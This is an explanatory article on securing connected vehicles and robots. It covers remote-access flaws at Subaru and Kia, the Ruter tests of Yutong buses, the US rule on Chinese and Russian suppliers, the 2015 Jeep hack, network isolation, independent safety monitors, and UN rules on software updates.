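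Curry and Shubham Shah tested Subaru's systems in November 2024. The customer app was well protected, but they found a separate portal for employees. A faulty password reset let them take over an employee's account, and they got past the second login check. They could then locate, unlock, start or stop connected Subarus in the US, Canada and Japan. They could also see where a car had been each time its engine started over the past year, to within five metres. The history for Curry's mother's car contained about 1,600 points. Viewing location history is the lowest power in the table, but a violent former partner could use it to find a victim.

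Subaru fixed its flaw within a day. Kia took about nine weeks to tell Curry that it had fixed its own. Neither company needed to update any cars, so the difference probably had more to do with how each handled the report than with how hard the repair was. Curry writes that no attacker had exploited either flaw.

Fixing the faulty login leaves a larger problem, which Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes as broad access by default. An employee in Texas could look up the billing details of a car owner in California during routine work without raising an alarm. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. A Subaru support employee could have access to a car only while its owner has an open support case. A Kia dealer could have access while the car is in the workshop, with a permission that expires the next day.

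Logs should record every use of these powers, but they help only if someone examines them. A program can compare each account's activity with its usual pattern and raise an alarm when, for example, a dealer who normally looks up 20 cars a day looks up 500. The owner can often detect misuse better than a program can. In both cases, a text message telling the owner that a new user had been added to the car would have exposed the takeover within minutes, at almost no cost.

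### After someone steals a password

If the back end sets no limit, a thief with a support engineer's password for the hospital robots could send an instruction to all 1,000 within seconds. If each account can command at most 10 different robots an hour, and the maker notices the theft after three hours, the thief could reach at most 30. An engineer who helps one robot at a time would rarely run into this limit. A thief with five stolen accounts could still reach 150 robots, so the back end also needs a combined limit for all accounts.

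Sometimes the maker has a good reason to command the whole fleet, for example if it discovers that version 8 steers into people. Two-person approval allows this without letting any one employee do it alone. One engineer requests the command, and another confirms it from a separate account and device. The maker has to keep a second engineer on call at night, and the robots keep moving during the few minutes that confirmation takes. The rule also achieves little if the second engineer approves everything out of habit, so the screen should show plainly what the command will do and how many robots it will reach.

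The stop command needs limits too, because 1,000 robots that stop at the same moment will block corridors and lifts and leave medicines undelivered. A single engineer should be able to stop one robot, or perhaps all the robots in one hospital, but stopping the whole fleet should require two engineers.

All these limits run on the back end, so an intruder who controls it can switch them off. The robot therefore needs its own rules. It can cap its speed at walking pace no matter who sends the command, and it can reject dangerous commands unless they are signed with a key that the back end doesn't hold.

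People next to the robot also need a way to override remote control. The emergency stop should work without a network connection, and a second switch should block remote commands until someone on site allows them again. No remote user should be able to cancel either one.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics used by armed forces and security teams, shows what can go wrong when the operator's control depends on the network. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an advisory from Spain's cyber security agency, INCIBE, on three flaws in the robot for which the agency knew of no fix. One flaw let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in. Another let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and stop them from taking back control, so a switch on the robot would be a much better safeguard than a handset on the same network.

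### Helping a robotaxi from a distance

A driverless taxi may be unable to determine whether it is allowed to cross a solid line to get past a fallen tree. In remote assistance, the car sends camera images to a person, who answers a question or suggests a path, and the driving system then carries out the manoeuvre itself. Waymo's remote staff mainly work this way. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over the network.

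Delay is the main reason to prefer remote assistance to remote driving. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If the images take 0.2 seconds to reach the remote driver and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, the car travels more than four metres before the driver's action has any effect, and the driver's reaction time adds to that distance. At 5 km/h, the car travels about 40 centimetres in the same 0.3 seconds. Remote driving is therefore much better suited to moving a stuck car out of the way than to carrying passengers through traffic. A few seconds' delay matters far less for advice, because the car is either waiting or driving itself.

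An attacker also gains less from stealing a remote assistant's account if it can only advise the car than from one that can drive it. The attacker could tell the car that a closed road is open, but the car should still brake for a person it detects. This protection fails when the car can't detect the danger, such as deep water on the road, and the car is most likely to ask for help in these situations.

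If the link fails, a remotely driven car must stop itself immediately because it has lost its driver, while a car that relies only on remote advice can continue until it next needs help, and then has to stop. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires the vehicle to enter a state of minimal risk if the radio link to its human supervisor breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to that link. Usually this means stopping in as safe a place as possible with the hazard lights on.

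Stopping protects the passengers but can block the road for everyone else. In June 2022, dozens of Cruise robotaxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco after losing contact with a server. Remote staff can also be overloaded while the network still works. When a power cut knocked out many of the city's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that answers came late and some cars stood in the road. An attacker who jammed the radio link or flooded the control room with requests could cause similar blockages without taking control of any car. An operator should therefore have enough staff for peak demand and limit how often cars need confirmation.

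UN Regulation No. 185 covers systems that can perform the entire driving task. Remote assistance is compatible with it because the system still does the driving, whereas a person who steers remotely has taken over the task, as a driver in the car would. If a maker's safety case depends on remote staff responding in time, it should include evidence about the staff and the communication link as well as the software.

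The UN bodies have not settled how to secure remote operation. In April 2026, the group responsible for R155 considered proposals on the remote operation of automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, whose summary of the minutes includes no decision on them. One difficulty is that R155 places its duties on the vehicle's maker, while the control room may belong to a taxi company that has never applied for a type approval. The maker can impose security requirements on that company by contract, as it does with suppliers, but R155 may not give authorities direct power to inspect the control room.

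### When the maker is the risk

The attacks discussed so far come from outsiders or dishonest employees, but the maker legitimately holds every power in the table. Signature checks protect a buyer only from software the maker did not sign. A buyer who distrusts the maker, or the government that can give the maker orders, needs other protection.

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, investigated this problem in 2025 using two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Its researchers drove the buses into a disused mine, where rock blocked outside signals, to observe each bus's communications.

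Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access each of its buses directly for updates and diagnostics. The connection used a Romanian SIM card and extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, which the platform's provider has since fixed. Outsiders might therefore also have been able to misuse the connection, although Ruter does not say how much access the vulnerabilities would have given them.

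Ruter found a path to the power supply but no attempt to use it, and later stressed that no safety incident had occurred. It found no risk of the buses sending out video, because their cameras had no internet connection. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that, according to the Norwegians, nobody could steer the buses remotely to cause a crash. The test did not compare a Chinese connected bus with a European one, because the European bus, a VDL, could not receive over-the-air updates. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* argues that the risk comes from the update technology rather than the country of origin, and mentions a new Mercedes bus with the same technology.

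According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible" and said there was no physical link between the communication unit and the steering, propulsion or brakes. It said updates required the operator's explicit approval and changed only comfort functions, displays and diagnostic software. Yutong said it stored EU vehicle data in Frankfurt and used it only for maintenance and improving performance.

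Much of this reply concerns things that Ruter had not alleged, such as remote steering. The two accounts conflict on the central point, because a bus without battery power doesn't move, whatever its communication unit is wired to. Ruter's account is more convincing because it had examined an actual bus, but a technical report that others could check would settle the matter better than two public statements. The promise about approval is also weak if the maker's own software requests the approval, because the maker can change that software. The operator needs its own equipment to block an update until the operator agrees.

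Ruter is building something like this. Its researchers found only one route between a bus's critical functions and the outside world, which makes the bus easy to isolate. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. Inspection won't reliably reveal a hidden function, but a delay gives other operators time to discover a problem first. The delay also holds up security fixes, so the operator needs a way to speed up urgent ones. Ruter warns that later buses, with more integrated systems, will be harder to isolate.

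British investigators agreed that someone could technically disable the buses remotely but found no evidence of sabotage, and purchases continued, according to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026). In Singapore, authorised staff must update public buses on site through a cable. Hemmer-Hansen's *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (2026) reports that the Danish operator Movia had 262 Yutong buses when the Norwegian results appeared, and that by September 2026 it planned to tighten its security.

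Some Finnish bus companies cut the connection, which stops the maker from reaching the bus. MTV Uutiset quotes Johanna Wallin of Helsinki's transport authority as saying that this also ends remote diagnostics and may affect repairs under warranty. Buyers could avoid the warranty problem by writing the right to disconnect into the purchase contract.

### The US rule on Chinese and Russian suppliers

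The United States bars certain suppliers. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its connected-vehicle rule, which covers the systems that link a car to outside networks and the software for automated driving. From model year 2027, companies may not sell cars that contain such software from suppliers tied to China or Russia. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. BIS explains that a carmaker with sufficient ties to either country can't sell new connected cars containing these technologies from model year 2027, even if it builds them in the United States.

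Importers and manufacturers must declare each year that they comply. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the declaration as the way companies report that they have investigated their supply chains. Investigating them is difficult because code passes through several layers of suppliers, some of whom refuse to show it. BIS can grant exceptions. It has issued three general ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*, and companies can also apply for their own.

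The largest exception is for software from before 17 March 2026. It may stay provided that no company tied to China or Russia changes it afterwards, according to Honigman's *Navigating New BIS Regulations*. Jacobs's *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul* adds that software could also stay if its Chinese owner transferred it to a non-Chinese owner before that date, which led to a wave of corporate restructuring.

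These exceptions make sense if the main worry is what a supplier might send to the cars later. They do nothing about a backdoor that is already in the code. They also make maintenance harder, because the engineers who know the old code best are no longer allowed to repair it. Unless another company learns the code well enough to take over, flaws may remain unfixed for longer than before.

BIS has already refused Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by China's Geely, the authorisation it needed, so Polestar will stop selling new cars in the United States from model year 2027. Volvo, which also belongs to Geely's group, may continue under specific conditions, as ClubAlfa's *Polestar faces US sales ban because of Chinese software* reports. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) takes the difference as a sign that BIS considers how each brand develops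 and manages its software as well as who owns it. Ford, an American company, has had to ask for permission to keep importing its Chinese-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

The rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Fortnam (2025), in *BIS makes flurry of changes to Chinese, Russian connected vehicle ban*, reports that BIS left commercial vehicles to a separate procedure. A full-size city bus weighs well over the limit, so the rule would not keep out the bus that Ruter tested. It doesn't cover hospital robots either. Power Progress predicts similar scrutiny of construction, farm and warehouse machines.

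Congress may go further. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reports that a July 2026 proposal added ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers with headquarters outside China. On 4 December, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) reported a bipartisan agreement on legislation that would phase in bans from January 2027, though the agreement is not yet law. Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* explains that a Senate defence bill would also keep such vehicles off military sites, starting after 1 July 2027 with those the BIS rule already prohibits. It adds that a similar provision was dropped from the previous year's bill.

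### Should buyers exclude suppliers by country?

The best argument for excluding a maker is that inspecting its software can't show that it will stay safe. Even if an expert examines every line of a bus's software and finds nothing wrong, the maker can replace it the next night with a validly signed update. The risk therefore depends on whether anyone could force the maker to misuse this power, and a government can put more pressure on companies under its jurisdiction than on foreign ones.

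RSIS points out that the mere threat of disabling a country's transport might be enough to influence its government. Helsinki's transport authority would reportedly use its buses to evacuate people in an emergency, so people could die if the buses were shut down then, even though nobody can steer them remotely.

The main argument against exclusion is that it addresses only one of the ways a maker's access can go wrong. Outsiders could have commanded the machines of Kia, Subaru and SharkNinja customers, and those companies are South Korean, Japanese and American. Movia's chief operating officer, Jeppe Gaard, says that any electric bus or car with online software can in principle be deactivated remotely, a point Thubron also reports in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*. A city that replaced its Yutong buses with European ones but left the new buses' connections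 open would still be exposed to anyone who broke into the new maker's back end.

Exclusion is also expensive. RSIS argues that for a trading centre such as Singapore, the economic damage would probably outweigh any gain in security. Exclusion also works slowly, because a ban on new sales leaves existing vehicles on the road. Polestar, for example, will keep servicing the cars it has already sold in the United States. Other governments could use the same reasoning to exclude American cars.

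For Ruter's buses, isolation seems better, because one gateway under the operator's control can protect against a hostile maker, a hacked maker and a dishonest employee. Isolation becomes less practical as vehicles depend more on their connections. A robotaxi that needs frequent help from its maker's staff can't run behind a gateway that delays every message by a day. If a company that a hostile government could direct makes such a vehicle, and a city couldn't manage without the fleet, excluding the supplier may be the only reliable protection.

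A buyer can also limit how much of its fleet depends on any one maker. Roughly half of the buses in the Helsinki region are electric, and half of those are Yutongs. If Yutong's back end disabled all its buses there, the region would lose about a quarter of its fleet. That would be a serious disruption, but the rest would still run. A hospital that buys all its delivery robots from one company, wherever that company is based, has no backup unless its staff can still carry the medicines themselves.

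## Which safety-critical parts should be connected at all?

Passwords, permissions and approval rules all leave a path from the network to the machine, and an attacker may find a way around them. For some parts, the maker can remove the path altogether. A 2015 attack on a Jeep Cherokee was possible because such a path existed.

### How a car radio reached the brakes

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they took control of an unmodified 2014 Jeep over a mobile phone network. The car's radio, which also ran the touch screen, had a mobile data connection and was wired to both of the car's internal networks, one for comfort functions such as heated seats and one for the brakes, steering and engine.

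The radio had two chips. The main chip handled the screen and the data connection but couldn't send messages to the car's controllers. The second chip could, but the main chip could only make it send messages from a built-in set, most of which had fixed contents.

Valasek and Miller connected to an open port, a numbered entry point for network traffic, to reach a service that the radio's programs used to exchange requests. The service required no password, and one of its functions ran any command it received. They used that function to install altered firmware on the second chip in about 25 seconds. The altered firmware let them send any message they chose from that chip.

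The second chip was the barrier between the internet and the brakes. It failed because it accepted new firmware from the main chip, the part it should have guarded against, without checking a signature. A signature check might not have been enough, since Valasek and Miller also noticed what looked like memory errors in the second chip's code, which they didn't need and never tested.

Some of the Jeep's controllers limited the damage. Most ignored workshop commands above 5 to 10 mph, so the researchers could disable the brakes or turn the steering wheel only at low speed. When the brake controller received contradictory messages about emergency braking, it switched that function off, whereas an older Toyota Prius had acted on whichever message arrived more often. The Jeep was still dangerous. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes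 a test drive in which the researchers cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch.

Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles with similar radios. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the mobile network operator closed the port on 22 July 2015, which immediately ended the risk of long-range attacks over its network. The software fix took much longer because owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 38% of the vehicles had the fix by the third quarter of 2015, 80% by mid-2016 and 98.6% by early 2017. In autumn 2015, about 880,000 vehicles still lacked it, and the closed port was their main protection.

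### What counts as a path

Nobody can remotely attack a part that no network path reaches, however many bugs its software has. This matters for robots because attackers could use 79% of the assessed flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database over a network or from nearby. That figure doesn't measure how many of the flaws could lead to injury.

An attack can reach a safety-critical part indirectly. The Jeep's brake controller had no radio of its own, and the attack came through two other chips. A technician's infected laptop can also carry an attack to a machine that is never online.

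Some paths into a safety-critical controller are easy to overlook. The US trucking association NMFTA (2026) found that several safety recalls of a Bendix truck brake controller had also fixed flaws that attackers could exploit wirelessly. Attackers could use radio to inject signals into a data link that runs over the power wires between truck and trailer. An engineer therefore has to trace every route by which a signal could reach a controller, not just check for antennas.

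### Removing and narrowing connections

The simplest way to protect a safety-critical part from remote attack is to leave it unconnected. A trailer's brake controller is normally a box under the dashboard of the towing car, as Cybernews' *Bluetooth brakes leave vehicles vulnerable to remote access and control* explains. The Australian company Elecbrakes put it on the trailer instead and linked it to the driver's phone by Bluetooth. iTnews' *Hackers can slam on Bluetooth-connected trailer brakes, researchers find* reports that the controller accepted commands from any Bluetooth device within 10 to 100 metres, so a stranger could apply the brakes at full force. A stranger's phone could not have connected to a wired controller.

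If a part needs a connection, the maker can close every port that the part doesn't use. Fiat Chrysler's fix did this, and the updated radios no longer accepted incoming connections. A car or robot rarely needs to accept them, because it can usually start every connection itself, for example by checking the back end for new commands.

A one-way link suits parts that only have to send data. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has a light source and the other has only a light sensor, so data physically cannot travel back. A battery controller could report its temperature this way without being able to receive commands. However, the controller gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat important ones, and it can't receive updates over the link.

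When commands must pass in, a gateway can check each one against a list and drop any that aren't on it. The robot's wheel-motor controller needs only a few kinds of message, such as a speed, a turning rate and a request for its status. The gateway can also check the values and block a command to drive at 3 metres per second if the list allows at most 1. An attacker can still do harm with permitted messages, for instance by ordering the robot forward at 1 metre per second when someone is standing in front of it. The gateway must not accept new software from the side it guards against, or it will fail as the Jeep's second chip did.

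Engineers can organise these choices with IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems. They group parts with similar security needs into zones and describe each permitted connection between zones, called a conduit. The standards recommend separate zones for safety-related parts, wireless devices, and equipment that people connect only temporarily, such as a technician's laptop. Each zone gets a target security level from 1, for protection against accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against attackers with great skill and resources. Engineers have to justify every conduit in writing, which in the Jeep would have included the wire from the radio to the brake network.

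NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends much the same for cars. Makers should limit connections between wireless units and the controllers for braking, steering, propulsion and power, and use strict lists to filter traffic between networks. If possible, critical safety signals should travel where no external interface can reach them, for example on a dedicated wire from a sensor to its controller. Makers should also remove unnecessary network services and be able to change routing rules quickly across a fleet. NHTSA cites the closing of the Jeep port as an example of such a change.

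The guidance is voluntary, so a US carmaker can ignore it. According to CHIP's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026), cars still lack strict separation between their networks a decade after the Jeep attack.

### Limits that software cannot lift

These methods reduce an attacker's chance of reaching a dangerous part, while a hardware limit restricts what the part can do once someone has reached it. If a delivery robot's motor and gears can't turn the wheels faster than 1.2 metres per second at full voltage, no command will make it go faster on a level floor. Similarly, an emergency stop that cuts the motor's power through a relay doesn't depend on the software.

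The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, shows what protection a maker loses by replacing such limits with software. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor its electron beam and mechanical interlocks, devices that block the beam unless the machine is set up safely. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that the manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software in the new model and decided not to duplicate all the old safeguards. Although only 11 machines were in use, they gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of those patients died.

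The Therac-20's software had bugs related to those in the Therac-25, but nobody noticed them until after the Therac-25 accidents because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. No attacker was involved in the accidents, but such interlocks block a dangerous command whatever its cause, so they would also stop one from an intruder.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. In February 1986, after three of the overdoses, AECL told a clinic that an overdose was impossible. The machine got hardware safeguards against software errors only after a recall in 1987.

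In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) writes that companies still often replace hardware backups with software, and that software often controls the backups that remain. To find out whether a limit depends on software, a maker can ask whether it would still hold if an attacker rewrote every program in the machine.

### The delivery robot, part by part

The table applies these methods to the hospital robots. A connection stays only if the robot needs it to do its job or the maker needs it to keep the robot safe.

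| Part | Connection kept | Reason to keep it | What the maker removes or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio module | Wi-Fi to the back end | Receives orders and updates, sends fault reports | All incoming connections and every unused service |
| Main computer with the navigation network | Radio module | Needs destinations and retrained networks | Any function that runs arbitrary commands |
| Camera | Main computer | The network steers by its images | Video to the back end, except during an approved support session |
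| Wheel-motor controller | Main computer, through a gateway | Has to follow a changing path | Unlisted messages, excessive speeds, updates that nobody at the robot has confirmed |
| Battery controller | One-way link to the main computer | The robot must know when to recharge | All commands, including changes to temperature and voltage limits |
| Emergency stop | None | Works through its own wire to a relay | Every network path |

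A lithium battery can catch fire if it overcharges, so the battery controller's limits belong with the safety-critical functions. The controller is easy to forget because it doesn't move anything.

The main computer is the hardest part to place because it must connect to both the radio module and the motors, bridging the two sides much as the Jeep's radio did. The gateway therefore needs its own chip, with software that the main computer can't replace. This costs a little more per robot, and engineers have to decide early which messages the motors will need. If a later function requires a new message, someone has to visit each robot to change the list.

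Many makers would want to see when people press the emergency stop. A one-way signal from the stop's relay can report that without giving anyone remote control of the stop.

### The case for keeping controllers connected

Isolating a controller from the network also prevents remote repairs. The eSync Alliance, which promotes over-the-air updates, argued in 2026 that waiting for a workshop visit can leave a car with a flawed brake or steering controller exposed for months. Its executive director, Mike Gardner, called such a flaw "often the hardest thing to fix", Business Motoring reports.

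The argument for remote updates is strong for controllers that attackers can already reach. According to CISA's *ICS Advisory* on radio-linked train brake devices, for example, the US railway association is pursuing replacement equipment and protocols rather than a software update. A part that takes commands by radio but can't be repaired without new hardware is exposed to remote attack without the benefit of remote repair.

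A security flaw is much less urgent in a controller that really is isolated. The stronger reason for remote updates is to fix ordinary faults. A bug that makes brakes release too early can kill people without any attacker, and every week spent waiting for a workshop appointment adds to the danger.

The alliance's main example, PerfektBlue, supports its case less well. These Bluetooth flaws affected entertainment systems in Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda cars, and CyberScoop mentions a fourth manufacturer that the researchers didn't name. But the alliance itself points out that most carmakers designed their update systems around entertainment systems. The delay arose as the supplier's fix passed from company to company, and a radio link to the brake controller would not have shortened it.

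People also disagree about how dangerous PerfektBlue was. An attacker needed the driver to accept a Bluetooth pairing with one click, though some cars accepted it automatically, according to TechRadar's *Bluetooth security flaws could affect thousands of Mercedes, Volkswagen, Skoda cars*. Volkswagen listed several other preconditions, and heise online's *PerfektBlue* rates the danger as generally much lower than the researchers suggested. The danger depends largely on whether an intruder in the entertainment system could reach the brakes, which depends on the gateway between them.

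Customers could reduce the danger from a 2026 flaw in Universal Robots' factory arms before installing an update. They could switch off the vulnerable remote-control service, allow only trusted computers to use it, or put the robot behind a firewall, according to Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026). An arm with the service off was safe from this flaw on the day of the announcement, even with the old software.

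But this protection depends on the customer. A factory or hospital may not know which of its computers can reach a robot, and a new cable or firewall change can open a path without anyone noticing. The maker should therefore ship the robot with unused services turned off, which is consistent with the duty in EU law to limit the attack surfaces of connected products.

### Updates that need someone at the machine

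A compromise is to deliver updates over the network but let a safety-critical controller install them only after someone at the machine confirms. The delivery robot could have a key switch that physically blocks writing to the wheel-motor controller's program memory until someone turns the key. The main computer downloads the update at night, and a porter turns the key the next morning while the robot is on its charger. In that position the switch also cuts power to the wheels, so the robot can't move during the update.

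This takes much less staff time than sending a technician. If a technician needs half an hour per robot, 1,000 robots take 500 hours plus travel, whereas porters who need one minute per robot would spend about 17 hours in total, spread across all the hospitals. The maker could remove a serious fault from most of the fleet in a few days and tell hospitals to park the robots until then.

The porter can't judge the software, so the controller must still check the signature itself. Otherwise, an attacker in the main computer could wait for a genuine update and swap in another file just before the porter turns the key. Requiring someone to turn a key only prevents an attacker from changing every motor controller in a single night. If a false update reaches a few hospitals first, the maker may notice before porters at the others turn their keys.

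Elecbrakes released fixed firmware on 6 July 2026, seven weeks after the researchers reported the flaws, but the fix relies on confirmation instead of a signature. An update can now start only from a phone that the owner has paired with the controller, and the company says pairing requires physical access to the brake pedal. Because the firmware is still unsigned, the controller cannot reliably verify that an update from a paired phone is genuine.

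The Elecbrakes case also shows how slowly owners install updates, which they have to start themselves in the app. The latest firmware takes only a minute or two to install, but in November, by the company's count, between 60% and 70% of the controllers that connected each day had it. That figure mostly leaves out trailers whose owners seldom open the app, so the share of all controllers may well be lower. An older model still had no fix.

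A hospital can assign someone to confirm updates by turning a key, but no one can make a million car owners do the same. For private cars, it may be better to let brake updates install without confirmation if the fault they fix is likely to kill people before an attacker misuses the update channel. Even then, the car should install them only while parked, and the brake controller should verify the full set of signatures itself.

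Local confirmation also helps when a buyer distrusts the supplier. An advisory risk assessment by the EU's NIS Cooperation Group (2026) recommends measures against high-risk suppliers, especially for processing systems, communication systems and vehicle control systems that can receive remote updates. Requiring local confirmation before a controller accepts new software would give such a supplier less power over it, though the controller would still run the supplier's original software.

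### When the dangerous part is a neural network

The robot's navigation network doesn't fit this scheme. It is safety-critical because it chooses where a heavy machine drives. It also needs frequent updates, since the maker keeps finding things it handles badly, such as glass doors, and a fix may require retraining the whole network. Isolating it would leave its known mistakes in place for months. Even an isolated network would still receive outside information through its camera, and someone could try to mislead it with stickers or a printed sign. NHTSA's guidance tells carmakers to consider such attacks on sensors.

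The maker can accept that the network will sometimes be wrong, or under someone else's control, and isolate a simpler part, called a safety monitor, that limits the consequences. On the delivery robot, this could be a laser scanner near the floor, with its own small processor, that cuts power to the wheels and applies a brake when something is too close ahead. It takes no messages from the main computer, and its software changes only when a technician connects a cable. Manual updates are tolerable because the program is short and its task rarely changes.

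"Too close" depends on the robot's stopping distance, which is vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the monitor's reaction time and a is the deceleration from braking. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot stops in 0.7 metres. At 2 metres per second it needs 2.4 metres, more than three times as far. The hardware limit on speed therefore greatly reduces the stopping distance the monitor must allow for. The monitor should measure speed with its own sensor on a wheel.

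The formula assumes that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.9 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop. The monitor would have to act at 2.6 metres to be sure of stopping the robot before they meet, and a robot that did this in a busy hospital corridor would rarely reach its destination. The maker has to choose a shorter distance and accept that someone may occasionally walk into a robot that is slowing down. Soft bumpers and low weight reduce the risk of injury when this happens.

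### What a simple monitor can and cannot catch

A monitor of this kind stops the robot from driving into a bed or a standing person, whether the cause is a bug, a stolen password or a bad update. It also works against a backdoor, which ordinary testing is unlikely to find. If stickers on a wall make version 8 steer into people, the monitor still stops the robot without recognising the stickers, because it reacts to the person in front of the robot.

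The monitor can only react to what its sensor detects. A laser beam may pass through a glass door, so the monitor could miss the same obstacle that the network misses. If its scanner is near the floor, the monitor also misses a tabletop at chest height or the top of a staircase, unless the maker adds sensors for them.

Such shared blind spots affect any risk calculation. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 km and the monitor misses one in 100 of the obstacles it should stop for. If the failures are independent, the robot hits something about once every million km. If most of the network's mistakes involve glass and the scanner can't detect glass either, the monitor prevents few of them. A different kind of sensor, such as ultrasound, would help more than a second camera.

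The monitor won't detect harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as a robot taking medicines to the wrong ward, filming a patient or parking in front of a fire exit. An attacker could also trigger the monitor to keep robots from moving. Stopping is usually the safest response in a hospital, but a robot that stops in a lift doorway may delay the response to an emergency.

The monitor's stops are useful evidence about a new model. In a staged rollout, the maker can count them through a one-way link and compare the 50 robots running version 8 with the rest. A rise in these stops is a warning because, unlike the network's own hard stops, they also happen when the network misses an obstacle that the monitor's sensor detects.

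Cars are harder to monitor. At 100 km/h, with the same reaction time and hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 61 metres to stop. A simple sensor with that range will sometimes mistake a road sign or a bridge for an obstacle, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash. The monitor would have to distinguish real obstacles from harmless objects, which makes it more complicated and more likely to need updates.

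A monitor that only measures distances also cannot check whether a car is obeying traffic rules. When Waymo's taxis drove past stopped school buses, the lane in front of them may have been clear, in which case such a monitor would not have braked. To catch that mistake, a monitor would have to recognise a school bus and its flashing lights, which would probably require a second neural network with its own updates.

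## How can a machine stay approved when its software keeps changing?

Isolation protects a few parts of a machine, but its maker keeps changing the rest. After ten updates, a car may brake and steer differently from the one an authority tested. Lawmakers designed type approval for machines that change little after leaving the factory, apart from an occasional recall for a bad part.

### Two recalls of the same Jeep

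In late 2025, the carmaker FCA US recalled plug-in hybrid Jeeps for two faults, one in an over-the-air update and one in the engine. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) shows that FCA had a temporary fix in place within a week of sending the update. According to NHTSA's record of the engine recall, the remedy was a software change followed by a new engine if needed, and FCA planned to send many owners their final letters only in May 2026.

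The software fault had also spread much faster than a bad engine part could, since a bad part enters cars only as fast as the factory builds them. The 24,238 affected Jeeps left the factory over more than two years, but apparently they all got the fault within days.

A car like this is a software-defined system, a machine whose functions depend mainly on software that the maker can change after sale. The table compares this kind of system with fixed hardware.

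| | Fixed hardware | Software-defined system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Months, because each machine needs a part and a workshop | Hours or days, if the machine is online |
| Spread of a fault | One production batch at a time | The whole fleet in a night |
| Evidence of the current state | Part numbers and inspection | Version records and hashes, which may be out of date |
| Ageing | Wear, which a mechanic can measure | New attacks, full memory, phone networks that close |

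*Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel et al., 2026) cites a count in which software problems accounted for 46% of US vehicle recalls in 2024, up from 14.2% in 2023. The figure seems to count vehicles rather than recalls, so a few very large recalls could explain much of the jump.

The third row of the table causes the most trouble for an authority. A mechanic can measure a worn brake disc, but nobody can see which version of the brake software a car is running, so the authority has to rely on the maker's records and on what the car reports.

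### What the maker must find out before each update

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), or R156, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets the rules for those records. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates, but not motorcycles. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, it has applied in the EU since 7 July 2026 to all new complete vehicles whose makers, after registration, send updates that affect approved characteristics.

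R156, like R155, requires an authority to audit the company first. The maker must have a software update management system (SUMS), the processes by which it prepares and delivers updates, and the SUMS certificate lasts up to three years. If the certificate expires, existing type approvals remain valid. Under R155 they would be reviewed, so a lapse is less serious for a carmaker under R156.

R156 defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. A neural network's weights are digital data, so a retrained network counts as a software update even if its code is unchanged.

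Before releasing an update, the maker must identify the target vehicles and confirm that the update is compatible with each one's last known hardware and software. The maker must also check which other systems depend on the updated one, and whether the update could affect anything the vehicle needs for safe and continued operation.

The maker then has to work out whether the update affects the type approval. It checks whether the update changes an approved system or adds, alters or enables a function that the car did not have when the authority approved it. If so, the maker considers whether the approval documents need changing and whether the old test results still apply to the updated car.

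The maker answers these questions itself. An authority sees the answers only if the maker applies to extend the approval or the authority asks for the records. This spares authorities from reviewing thousands of trivial updates. But new tests cost money and take time, so a maker in a hurry has a reason to decide that the old results still apply.

The records are the main check on such decisions. The maker must document each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those are type-approved, and whether the maker sought approval. The maker must also confirm that the update passed its tests and that cars can install it safely and securely.

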